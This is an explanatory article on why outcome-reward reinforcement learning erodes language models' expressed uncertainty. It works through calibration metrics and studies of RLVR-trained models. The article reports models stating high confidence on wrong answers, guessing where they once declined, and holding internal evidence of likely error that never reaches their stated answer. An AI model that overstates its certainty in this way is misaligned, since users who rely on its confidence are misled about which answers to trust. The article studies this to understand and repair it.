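# Why Outcome-Reward Reinforcement Learning Erodes a Language Model's Expressed Uncertainty

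## Outcome rewards and the ways a model shows uncertainty

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one of them. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model produces whole responses, a scorer grades them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring responses more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final result, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a program does the grading, by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, introduced the name.

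RLVR is very effective at improving the accuracy it rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. But models that began with sensible levels of confidence often become overconfident during reinforcement learning, as Damani, Puri and colleagues note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Explaining why requires looking at the update rule used in training and distinguishing between at least five measurements that are all called "uncertainty" but often disagree.

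### One question, eight attempts

For example, a model might be trained on the question "How many positive whole numbers divide 360?", whose answer is 24. The model is called the policy in this setting, and it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It writes a group of eight complete responses, called rollouts, each with its own reasoning. A program extracts the final number from each rollout and assigns a reward of 1 if it is 24 and 0 if it is not. If two rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Training raises the probability of the two above-average rollouts and lowers the probability of the six below-average ones, then moves on to other questions.

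Real training runs repeat this loop at scale. The first *DeepSeek-R1* model trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. It received one reward for correctness and an equally weighted one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts, a mix of maths problems and instructions with a checkable constraint, and gave a reward of 10 instead of 1 for a correct response. Neither run scored the reasoning itself. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) expresses this formally as a reward that is zero at every token except the last.

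How does one number at the end change the probabilities of several thousand tokens? Through the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the model's weights so that expected reward goes up:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\,(r - b)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline. The gradient of the log-probability is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely. The sign of $(r-b)$ determines whether training makes that change or its opposite, and its magnitude determines how strongly.

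The baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. With $b = 0$, the six wrong rollouts on the divisor question would contribute nothing, and they would lose probability only because the two right ones gained some. With $b = 0.25$, the right rollouts get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so all eight contribute to the gradient. Subtracting $b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the rollout being scored, because a policy's probabilities always sum to 1 and an equal push on every possible response cancels out on average. The reward minus $b$ is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better this response did than the policy usually does on this question.

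Algorithms differ mostly in where they get $b$. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict the reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) averages the rewards of the other rollouts in the group. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to avoid the expense of the second network, averages the whole group and then also divides by the group's standard deviation:

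$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For the divisor question the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trace one form of overconfidence to this division by the standard deviation. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping, which stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once that probability has moved outside a set range around its old value. Many runs add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model. The penalty's weight is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, while Damani and colleagues left it out.

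Under an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, without checking whether an expression of uncertainty was appropriate. If one of the two correct responses contains "I'm fairly sure it's 24", that phrase gets the same +1.73 as the step that factorised 360. If a wrong response contains the same phrase, the phrase gets −0.58.

When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the numerator is zero for each of them, so the group produces almost no update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong. For example, a group of eight confident wrong answers leaves the policy almost unchanged.

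### Five readings of uncertainty

The reading that engineers watch most during training is token entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.08 bits. Training software usually logs the average over all the tokens of all the rollouts, and a steep fall in that average, often to near zero, is called entropy collapse. The average is crude because, as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out, it combines successful and failed attempts, reasoning and formatting tokens, and the effects of response length. *Don't Blink* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, computes one entropy over the whole response and another over the answer tokens alone, because the two may carry different signals.

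Agreement among sampled answers can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. If a model answers the same question ten times, and seven responses end in 24 and three in 18, the agreement is 0.7. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses this fraction, the share of samples that give the most common answer, as the confidence score. For answers in prose, where "Paris" and "the capital of France" should count as one answer, semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) converts this entropy to a confidence using $\exp(-\text{entropy})$, with natural logarithms. For the same seven-three split, this gives 0.54, compared with 0.7 from the agreement score.

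A measure that needs less compute uses the probability that the model gave to the answer's tokens in a single response. Multiplying the token probabilities would penalize longer answers, so the usual formula is a geometric mean, which gives 0.6 for two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. A model that reasons first has normally settled on an answer in its reasoning, so writing it down afterward is close to copying. Damani and colleagues found that this inflates the score.

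The token score is also fragile in models that do not reason first. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers by score also changed, so no simple rescaling would undo the difference. Anyone who reports "the model's probability" for an answer ought to report the prompt as well.

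Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes in its response when prompted for one, as in "24, 95%". It takes one response and needs only the text, so it is the easiest measure of uncertainty to get from a commercial model. In the classification of *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), agreement also needs only text but takes one run per sample, while token probabilities take one run but require access to the model's internal numbers. However, the "95" in a stated confidence is itself a pair of sampled tokens, shaped by the same training as the answer.

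Ordinary users see a model's uncertainty as hedging, in phrases like "I think", "probably" and "I'm not certain". Abstention, or declining to answer, is the extreme form of hedging. To measure hedging, researchers have another model rate how decisive the wording is from 0 to 1, then compare the rating with some internal measure. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines faithfulness as 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence across the claims in a response. A model can lose points by hedging on an answer it would give every time or, more commonly, by not hedging on an answer that would vary between attempts. Without a special prompt, the models in *MetaFaith* (2025) often produced no hedges, and their average decisiveness was near 1.0 even where their internal confidence was very low. Hedges are also hard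 to turn into numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found them a less reliable source of calibrated scores than explicit percentages.

Suppose a model answers the divisor question with 24 half the time and 18 half the time, and writes "I am 95% confident" after either answer. Its stated confidence and the variation in its answers then indicate different levels of uncertainty.

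Agreement between rollouts is 0.5, while stated confidence is 0.95. The probability of the answer tokens is probably close to 1, since each rollout's reasoning has already arrived at its number. Average token entropy may well be low too, because the rollouts may diverge at one early token ("divisors" or "proper divisors") and then continue with hundreds of routine tokens. There are no hedges. Four of the five measures suggest confidence, and only agreement shows that the model cannot settle on an answer. The stated confidences are also inconsistent. The answers 24 and 18 cannot both be right, so confidence in the two should sum to at most 1, but it sums to 1.9. Damani and colleagues ran this check on real models and found that, on datasets outside the training domain, their RLVR-trained model's confidences in rival answers summed to more than 1.

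The same sort of conflict appears in longer reasoning. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the reasoning of seven models step by step, using three estimates of confidence. They based one on hidden states (the model's internal activations), one on token probabilities, and one on whether resampled steps agreed with the original. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the estimates averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 respectively on a set of very hard expert questions. Its wording was rated 0.55 for decisiveness, and it got 11% of the questions right. Some of that spread comes from the scales, since the token-probability estimate has no natural maximum and Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap it at 1. But the order of the estimates also changes between models. On AIME problems, the highest of the three was the hidden-state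 estimate for QwQ-32B and the token-probability estimate for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

The five measure different things, and training can change one without changing another. A remedy that restores token entropy, for example, does not by itself change the "95%" that the model states. Testing whether each measure predicts which answers are right is probably more useful than asking which one is the model's real uncertainty.

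### Scoring confidence on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states a confidence for each. It states 90% for five of its answers, and four of those are right. It states 60% for the other five, and two of those are right, for a total of six correct answers out of ten.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 90%, nine in ten should be right. This model is overconfident at both levels, since its 90% answers are right 80% of the time and its 60% answers 40% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages those gaps. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width is the usual choice), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

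$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Half the answers have a gap of 0.1 and half have a gap of 0.2, so ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, the four right answers add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the two right answers add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225.

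AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and lower confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

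The table sets this model beside three others that write the same number every time.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 6 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 90% on all ten, easier questions | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The model in the last row always writes 90% and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but every pair of answers is tied on confidence, so a user can't tell which of the ten to double-check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point with a constant 0.6, and they call the missing ability discrimination. Similarly, a model that attaches "I might be wrong" to every answer can match its overall error rate without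 helping a user find the errors.

Acting on a confidence score requires discrimination, and when discrimination is weak, filtering out errors also removes many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, they also had to withhold 52% of the correct ones. Most of the published AUROC values they collected for factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 about 28% of correct answers were lost.

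A model's ECE and Brier score can improve after training just because its accuracy rose. In the table, the 90% model has by far the best Brier score, 0.09, because its questions were easier for it, even though its confidence shows no discrimination. Likewise, a model that always writes 100% has an ECE equal to its error rate, so if training raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its ECE halves from 0.40 to 0.20 without any change in how it reports confidence. RLVR usually raises accuracy, so a better ECE or Brier score afterward may have nothing to do with uncertainty, and AUROC has to be read alongside both.

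The Brier score has one property that ECE lacks, and several of the proposed remedies depend on it. It is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $q$. The expected cost is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on $q$, and the first is smallest at $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. Some other reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $q$ and the outcome, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%.

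The log score, $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper. Unlike the Brier penalty, which is at most 1, its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. At 99.9% stated confidence, that penalty is 6.9 with natural logarithms.

### Why low entropy is not itself a fault

Falling entropy is only sometimes damage, though discussions of RLVR often treat it that way. On the divisor question, for example, a model might answer 24 on 20% of its attempts before training and spread the rest evenly over ten wrong numbers, which gives its final answers an entropy of 3.4 bits. If it answers 24 on 95% of attempts after training, the entropy falls to 0.45 bits, mostly because it gives far fewer wrong answers. A model should have low entropy when it is both sure and right, as it should be on 7 × 8.

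Some evidence suggests that sharpening can help even by itself. *ERR+* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Agarwal and colleagues in which minimising entropy alone improved reasoning accuracy. The same paper describes a method that penalised average entropy during the thinking phase and lost accuracy, apparently because it suppressed the tokens at which the model explores alternatives. So it matters where entropy is reduced. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* concludes from experiments on a 3-billion-parameter model, trained under a range of settings, that higher overall entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better results.

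Entropy is limited as a warning sign because it doesn't measure whether answers are correct. A model that answers 18 on 95% of its attempts, with the rest spread the same way, also has an entropy of 0.45 bits. Distinguishing the two cases requires information about correctness, so *Not All Entropy Is Equal* measures entropy separately on the rollouts that the verifier accepted and the ones it rejected.

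## What outcome training erodes and what it leaves in place

Before the term RLVR existed, researchers already knew that later training could spoil a model's calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probability a model gave to an option was close to that option's actual chance of being right. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found the same for pretrained GPT-4, with an ECE of about 0.7% on a set of exam questions. Calibration got much worse after OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2026) attributes the damage to a reward that is not a proper scoring rule.

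*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) then found that some of the loss could be recovered. When models trained on human feedback were asked to state their confidence, the stated number was usually better calibrated than the token probabilities. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan et al., 2025) calls the record mixed, because other researchers later found that many such models overstate their certainty.

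The lesson from those years was that reinforcement learning damages the calibration of token probabilities, and that asking the model to state its confidence as a number recovers some of it. RLVR fits this pattern less well, because the signs of uncertainty have moved in different directions and some of the largest changes appear before any reinforcement learning starts.

### The answer token copies out a verdict

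The probability of the answer token has been the least reliable measure of confidence after outcome training. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured it in three Qwen3 models on multiple-choice commonsense questions and on judging whether a prompt is safe or unsafe. They trained each model in two ways, with 500 examples per task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a known correct output, taught the model to give the right label immediately. RLVR, in the form of GRPO without a KL penalty, let the model reason first and rewarded it if the final label was right. Confidence was the probability of the label token. The table gives three of their comparisons, in percent.

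| Model and task | Training | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, commonsense | none | 32.5 | 29.9 |
| | SFT | 31.5 | 7.4 |
| | RLVR | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| 4B, safety | none | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| | SFT | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| | RLVR | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 8B, commonsense | none | 19.5 | 16.8 |
| | SFT | 18.7 | 6.0 |
| | RLVR | 16.2 | 14.8 |

RLVR was about 3 points more accurate than SFT on average. It also lowered calibration error (ECE) relative to the starting model, but almost entirely by improving accuracy. ECE nearly matched the error rate both before and after RLVR, as it would for a model that always assigns 100% confidence to its answer.

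The figures in Yaldiz and colleagues' paper support the claim that RLVR left in place overconfidence the starting models already had. They don't support the paper's stronger claim that RLVR produces extremely overconfident models. The starting models could already reason before answering, so earlier training may have caused this overconfidence. The comparison with SFT is also confounded, because the SFT models gave their labels without reasoning first. They therefore differ from the RLVR models in both the training objective and whether they reason before giving a label.

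That second difference probably matters a lot. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so Yaldiz and colleagues checked whether the starting models ever gave a label a modest probability. They drew 64 rollouts per question. In between 94.6% and 99.9% of the rollouts, depending on the model and task, the model gave the label a probability above 0.99, whether or not the label was right, so RLVR had almost no better-calibrated behaviour to reinforce.

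To find out why, they took a question that the model had answered with one label and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had ended in another label. The model switched to the new label in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The label token repeats the reasoning's conclusion, and its probability carries very little information about whether the reasoning was sound.

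Their repair takes only the label token out of the GRPO update and trains it with a separate cross-entropy loss, which is the log score applied to a target distribution. The target puts 100% on the chosen label if the answer is right and is split evenly over all the options if it is wrong. ECE was lower than with plain GRPO in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by up to 8.4 points, and accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points. The gains held on two datasets the models had not trained on.

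The even split builds in some overconfidence, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose that rollouts of a certain kind are right with probability $p$, and that there are $K$ options. The loss is lowest when the label's probability equals its average target:

$$q = p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

This target is higher than $p$ unless the model is never wrong. With two options and $p = 0.7$, the model should learn to put a probability of 0.85 on its label. Yaldiz and colleagues accept the gap because a lower target could make the model print a label that contradicts its reasoning. On the safety task, where accuracy was about 89%, the formula alone implies an ECE between 5 and 6 points. They measured 7.1 to 8.7, so the method has probably achieved most of what it can there.

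### Stated confidence often improves

The evidence on calibration is more favorable for stated confidence than for answer-token probabilities, but also more contradictory. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from six datasets and chose one of ten confidence ranges. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count is slightly unreliable because the published figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to three decimals in every column, probably because one set was copied by mistake.

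The gain seems to come from the reasoning text itself. When Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning off at successive points and asked for a confidence estimate, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as more of the text was included, while the ordinary models showed no such trend. When they had GPT-4.1 remove the alternatives and backtracking from one model's reasoning, that model's ECE on trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Adding three worked examples of exploratory reasoning to the prompt reduced the ECE of GLM-4, an ordinary model, from 0.150 to 0.029 without any training.

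So exploring alternatives helps a model to state a sensible number. But we can't infer from this what the outcome reward contributes, because most of these models differ from their counterparts in several stages of training. A cleaner test compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and Zeng and colleagues have two such pairs. The starting points are DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which learned by SFT on reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1. Two other groups then trained them further with reinforcement learning, one on code (DeepCoder, 14B) and one on maths (Skywork-OR1, 32B).

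| Test | 14B accuracy | 14B ECE | 32B accuracy | 32B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME maths | 46.7% → 57.7% | 0.342 → 0.222 | 65.7% → 51.3% | 0.240 → 0.183 |
| GPQA science | 54.0% → 56.1% | 0.244 → 0.225 | 62.6% → 63.6% | 0.217 → 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA | 40.7% → 41.4% | 0.386 → 0.378 | 48.1% → 50.4% | 0.352 → 0.298 |
| LiveBench logic | 58.7% → 62.7% | 0.265 → 0.222 | 73.3% → 84.7% | 0.152 → 0.074 |

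Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves calibration beyond what SFT achieves. For the 14B pair, the improvement again comes mostly from higher accuracy. ECE fell by almost exactly as much as accuracy rose on all four tests (0.120 against 0.110 on AIME, 0.043 against 0.040 on LiveBench). The 32B pair looks more like a real change. On GPQA and SuperGPQA, its ECE fell by more than its accuracy rose, so average confidence must have come down. Its AUROC rose from 0.777 to 0.876 on LiveBench and hardly moved on GPQA or SuperGPQA. The 32B result on AIME is harder to trust, because the model got worse at competition maths after training on maths, which is odd.

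Yoon and colleagues also tested the same 32B pair on factual questions, where the reinforcement learning step had little effect. ECE rose slightly on both factual datasets, from 0.042 to 0.052 and from 0.195 to 0.219, while AUROC rose by about 0.01. Damani and colleagues, by contrast, found overconfidence in their own RLVR-trained model, so outcome training evidently doesn't have one fixed effect on stated confidence.

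Reasoning models can be better calibrated than ordinary models and still be overconfident. Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five question sets with four styles of prompt: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. For each model, Mei and colleagues also correlated accuracy with expected calibration error across the datasets and prompts. If a model lowers its confidence on harder questions, the two should be nearly unrelated. The correlation was −1 for Gemini, close to that for DeepSeek and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude, so confidence mostly stayed the same as the questions got harder.

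The same study varied how long Claude and o3-mini could reason. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although the abstract stresses the opposite. The benefit depended on whether reasoning could help answer the question. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that GPT-4 had tended to get wrong, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. Among questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Any set of wrong answers will look overconfident, so the rise with effort is more informative than the level. A model that lacks a fact may use the extra reasoning to justify its guess.

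Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report a similar effect on climate claims. They took sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, removed the confidence label that the scientists had attached ("low", "medium", "high" or "very high"), and asked models to guess it. As they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning allowance from 0 to 384 tokens, its guesses went from 6% to 21.3% too confident. On a similar task about which substances cause cancer, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. Accuracy on the climate labels started at 41.7%, peaked at 45.0% with a short allowance, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum.

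This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The task measures whether a model can guess how sure a panel of experts was, not whether it knows if its own answer is right. The experiment also covered only one model and changed a setting that users control, not the model's training. Lacombe and colleagues recommend search as the remedy because it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. But the reports are online with the labels printed beside the sentences, so the model may have looked up some of the labels.

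### Abstention nearly disappears

Models' willingness to say "I don't know" has fallen much further than their calibration. Zeng and colleagues counted how often each model declined to answer factual questions from two datasets, SimpleQA and FreshQA.

| Size | Instruction-tuned | SFT on reasoning traces | Reinforcement learning on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

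The extra attempts were nearly all wrong. On the questions that the 32B instruction-tuned model had declined, the SFT model was right 3.7% of the time and the reinforcement learning model 3.2%. Both overstated their confidence by a wide margin (ECE of 0.717 and 0.653). Abstentions also fell between DeepSeek's full-size models, from 480 for DeepSeek-V3 to 81 for R1, although R1 got 11.4% of the extra questions right.

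At 14B and 32B, almost all of the drop came with SFT, and the outcome reward made no visible difference. The reasoning models started from the base model and never went through the general training that had taught the instruction-tuned models to decline, so part of the gap may be a habit they never acquired rather than one they lost. Reasoning models also don't always decline less often. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's own comparison, in which its reasoning model o1 declined more questions than GPT-4o did.

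The counts show that an outcome reward didn't bring abstention back. This is consistent with a reward that scores abstentions and wrong answers alike as zero.

### Doubt moves into the reasoning

Reasoning models write far more expressions of doubt than ordinary models do, and these appear in the reasoning, before the answer.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label behaviours such as planning, self-correction and expressions of doubt in 15,282 reasoning traces. The traces came from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, tested on six benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, 25–85% of the reasoning models' traces expressed doubt, compared with 4–28% for the ordinary models. The paper reports this as a three- to sevenfold increase.

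Traces that expressed doubt were less likely to end in a right answer, by 13.9 points for text models and 16.1 points for models that also take images. Nyandwi and colleagues count this against hedging because training ought to amplify behaviours that go with success. That seems the wrong test for doubt. A model that hedges when it is likely to be wrong should be wrong more often when it hedges, so lower accuracy on those answers is a good sign.

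Their comparison within single questions gives a stronger reason to doubt the reasoning model's hedges. They sampled eight traces for each of 250 maths problems from Qwen3-4B, and compared attempts at the same problem with and without an expression of doubt. In the reasoning version, the difference in accuracy was a negligible 0.6 points. In the ordinary version, attempts that expressed doubt were 9.4 points less accurate. So the reasoning model's hedges mark hard problems but don't help to identify its wrong attempts. The ordinary model hedged much less often, but its hedges were more informative.

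The study also reports that "confidence calibration", meaning certainty that matches the strength of the reasoning, predicts success better than almost anything else. Text models were right 99.6% of the time when the judge saw calibrated confidence and 20.0% when it did not. This result deserves little weight because the judge had the correct answer, and a confident argument for a wrong answer is bound to look overconfident to someone who knows it is wrong.

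As with abstention, the change comes before reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3, an open 7B model, after SFT but before RLVR. Doubt appeared in 33.1% of traces from the version trained on reasoning and in 1.0% from the other. Among reasoning models that take images, doubt also became less common with size, falling from 66.7% of traces at 2 billion parameters to 43.7% at 32 billion.

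Hedges may be useful even if they are poor at flagging errors. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues studied a method that trains a model on its own outputs, produced with extra information in the prompt. The method shortened the reasoning and sometimes made the model worse at maths, a decline they trace to the loss of expressed doubt. In Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment, removing phrases such as "maybe" from the reasoning worsened ECE on trivia questions from 0.042 to 0.109 but improved AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. Without the hedges, the model almost always stated a confidence of 95% or 65%, and it was usually right at 95% and wrong at 65%. The hedges had lowered its confidence to better match its accuracy, but they had not helped it separate right answers from wrong ones.

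### Where the useful signal is

Even if neither the answer token nor the hedges can be used to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, something else in the trace still can. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same pool of maths problems. The first was trained by SFT on correct traces from a stronger model, and the second by GRPO with an outcome reward. The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own reasoning and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities at each token. They scored confidence by how sharply peaked the next-token distribution was, and tested the score before, during and after the reasoning.

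After the reasoning, the outcome-trained model's confidence was the best guide to which solutions were correct. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the 10% with the highest average confidence, and took a majority vote among those. This raised the outcome-trained model's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks to 62.8%, from 57.4% with a vote among all the samples. The same filter lowered the SFT model's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%.

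The filter compares attempts at the same problem, so it has to pick out sound attempts and can't succeed just by recognising which problems are hard. Much of the average gain comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, but the score on the much larger MATH-500 set also rose, from 83.2% to 86.7%.

The same model had the worst signal before it began reasoning. Li and colleagues tested whether confidence at the end of the prompt predicted which problems the model would solve. The average AUROC was 0.594 for the starting model and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. A value that far below 0.5 means that the model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. On MATH-500 the AUROC was 0.255, so reversing the ranking would give a respectable 0.745. The confidence score depends only on the distribution over the first token of the response, so it may reflect little more than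 which stock phrase the model opens with.

Averaged over the AIME 2024 problems, the outcome-trained model's confidence starts out almost the same on right and wrong attempts, then separates once the model has committed to an approach. Ignoring the first 60% of each trace and keeping the top 5% of traces raised voting accuracy to 63.5%. Li and colleagues chose that window by looking at AIME 2024, which is also one of their four test sets, and they studied only one model and one subject. Still, their study is the best evidence that outcome training can make a sign of uncertainty clearer. The tokens leading up to the answer contained information that was missing from the probability of the final label in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments.

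Other measurements of the trace also help predict whether the answer is right. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* does this with an AUROC of up to 0.807, using features of how token-level uncertainty changes over the trace, such as its slope. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that the length of the trace helps too. Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning on science questions went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence.

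Confidence can also be estimated from the model's hidden states instead of its text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these states to predict whether the answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) fitted one to a model that forecasts world events. The probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were nearly right below 50% but much too high above it. Events given a 93% probability happened 70% of the time, and those given 75% happened only 44% of the time. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes outperformed stated confidence in all three domains it tested. Probes worked best in the middle layers, and calibration often got worse in the last layers, where the model turns its internal state into words.

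The probe results don't quite establish that the model knows how likely it is to be right and fails to say so. A probe is trained on examples labelled right or wrong, so its good calibration comes partly from that training, and the model may not use the information the probe finds. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its probe, placed where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, was far better calibrated than the reasoning model's stated confidence, even on new benchmarks, but it was poor at choosing the best of several answers. We would expect this result if the probe mainly detects how hard the question is, much as the hedges in Nyandwi and colleagues' traces do.

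### Which signs erode, survive and grow

Reasoning training as a whole most clearly erodes abstention and the usefulness of the answer token's probability as a sign of uncertainty. The outcome reward alone doesn't explain either loss, since abstention vanished during SFT and the answer token's probability was already near 100% before RLVR began. Token entropy also falls steeply in many RLVR runs. Hedging in the reasoning grows, mostly through SFT. The hidden states and the token probabilities along the trace still carry information about correctness, and in Li and colleagues' experiment the outcome reward made these token probabilities more useful for choosing among finished answers. Stated confidence can go either way, depending on the task and on what the model could do before reinforcement learning.

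The view that training hides a model's doubt without removing it is therefore about half right. Reasoning models do contain usable evidence about their own errors, and much of it never reaches the answer. But the probe results come from models that had already finished training, so they can't show how much evidence was there before. The surviving evidence also does little for ordinary users, who see one answer and perhaps a percentage, not hidden states or dozens of sampled traces.

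## Explanation one: the reward pays for guessing

The simplest explanation for why models stop saying "I don't know" is that guessing gets a higher average reward than abstaining. Suppose a user asks for the birth year of an obscure sculptor, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the average reward is 0.3 for guessing and 0 for abstaining.

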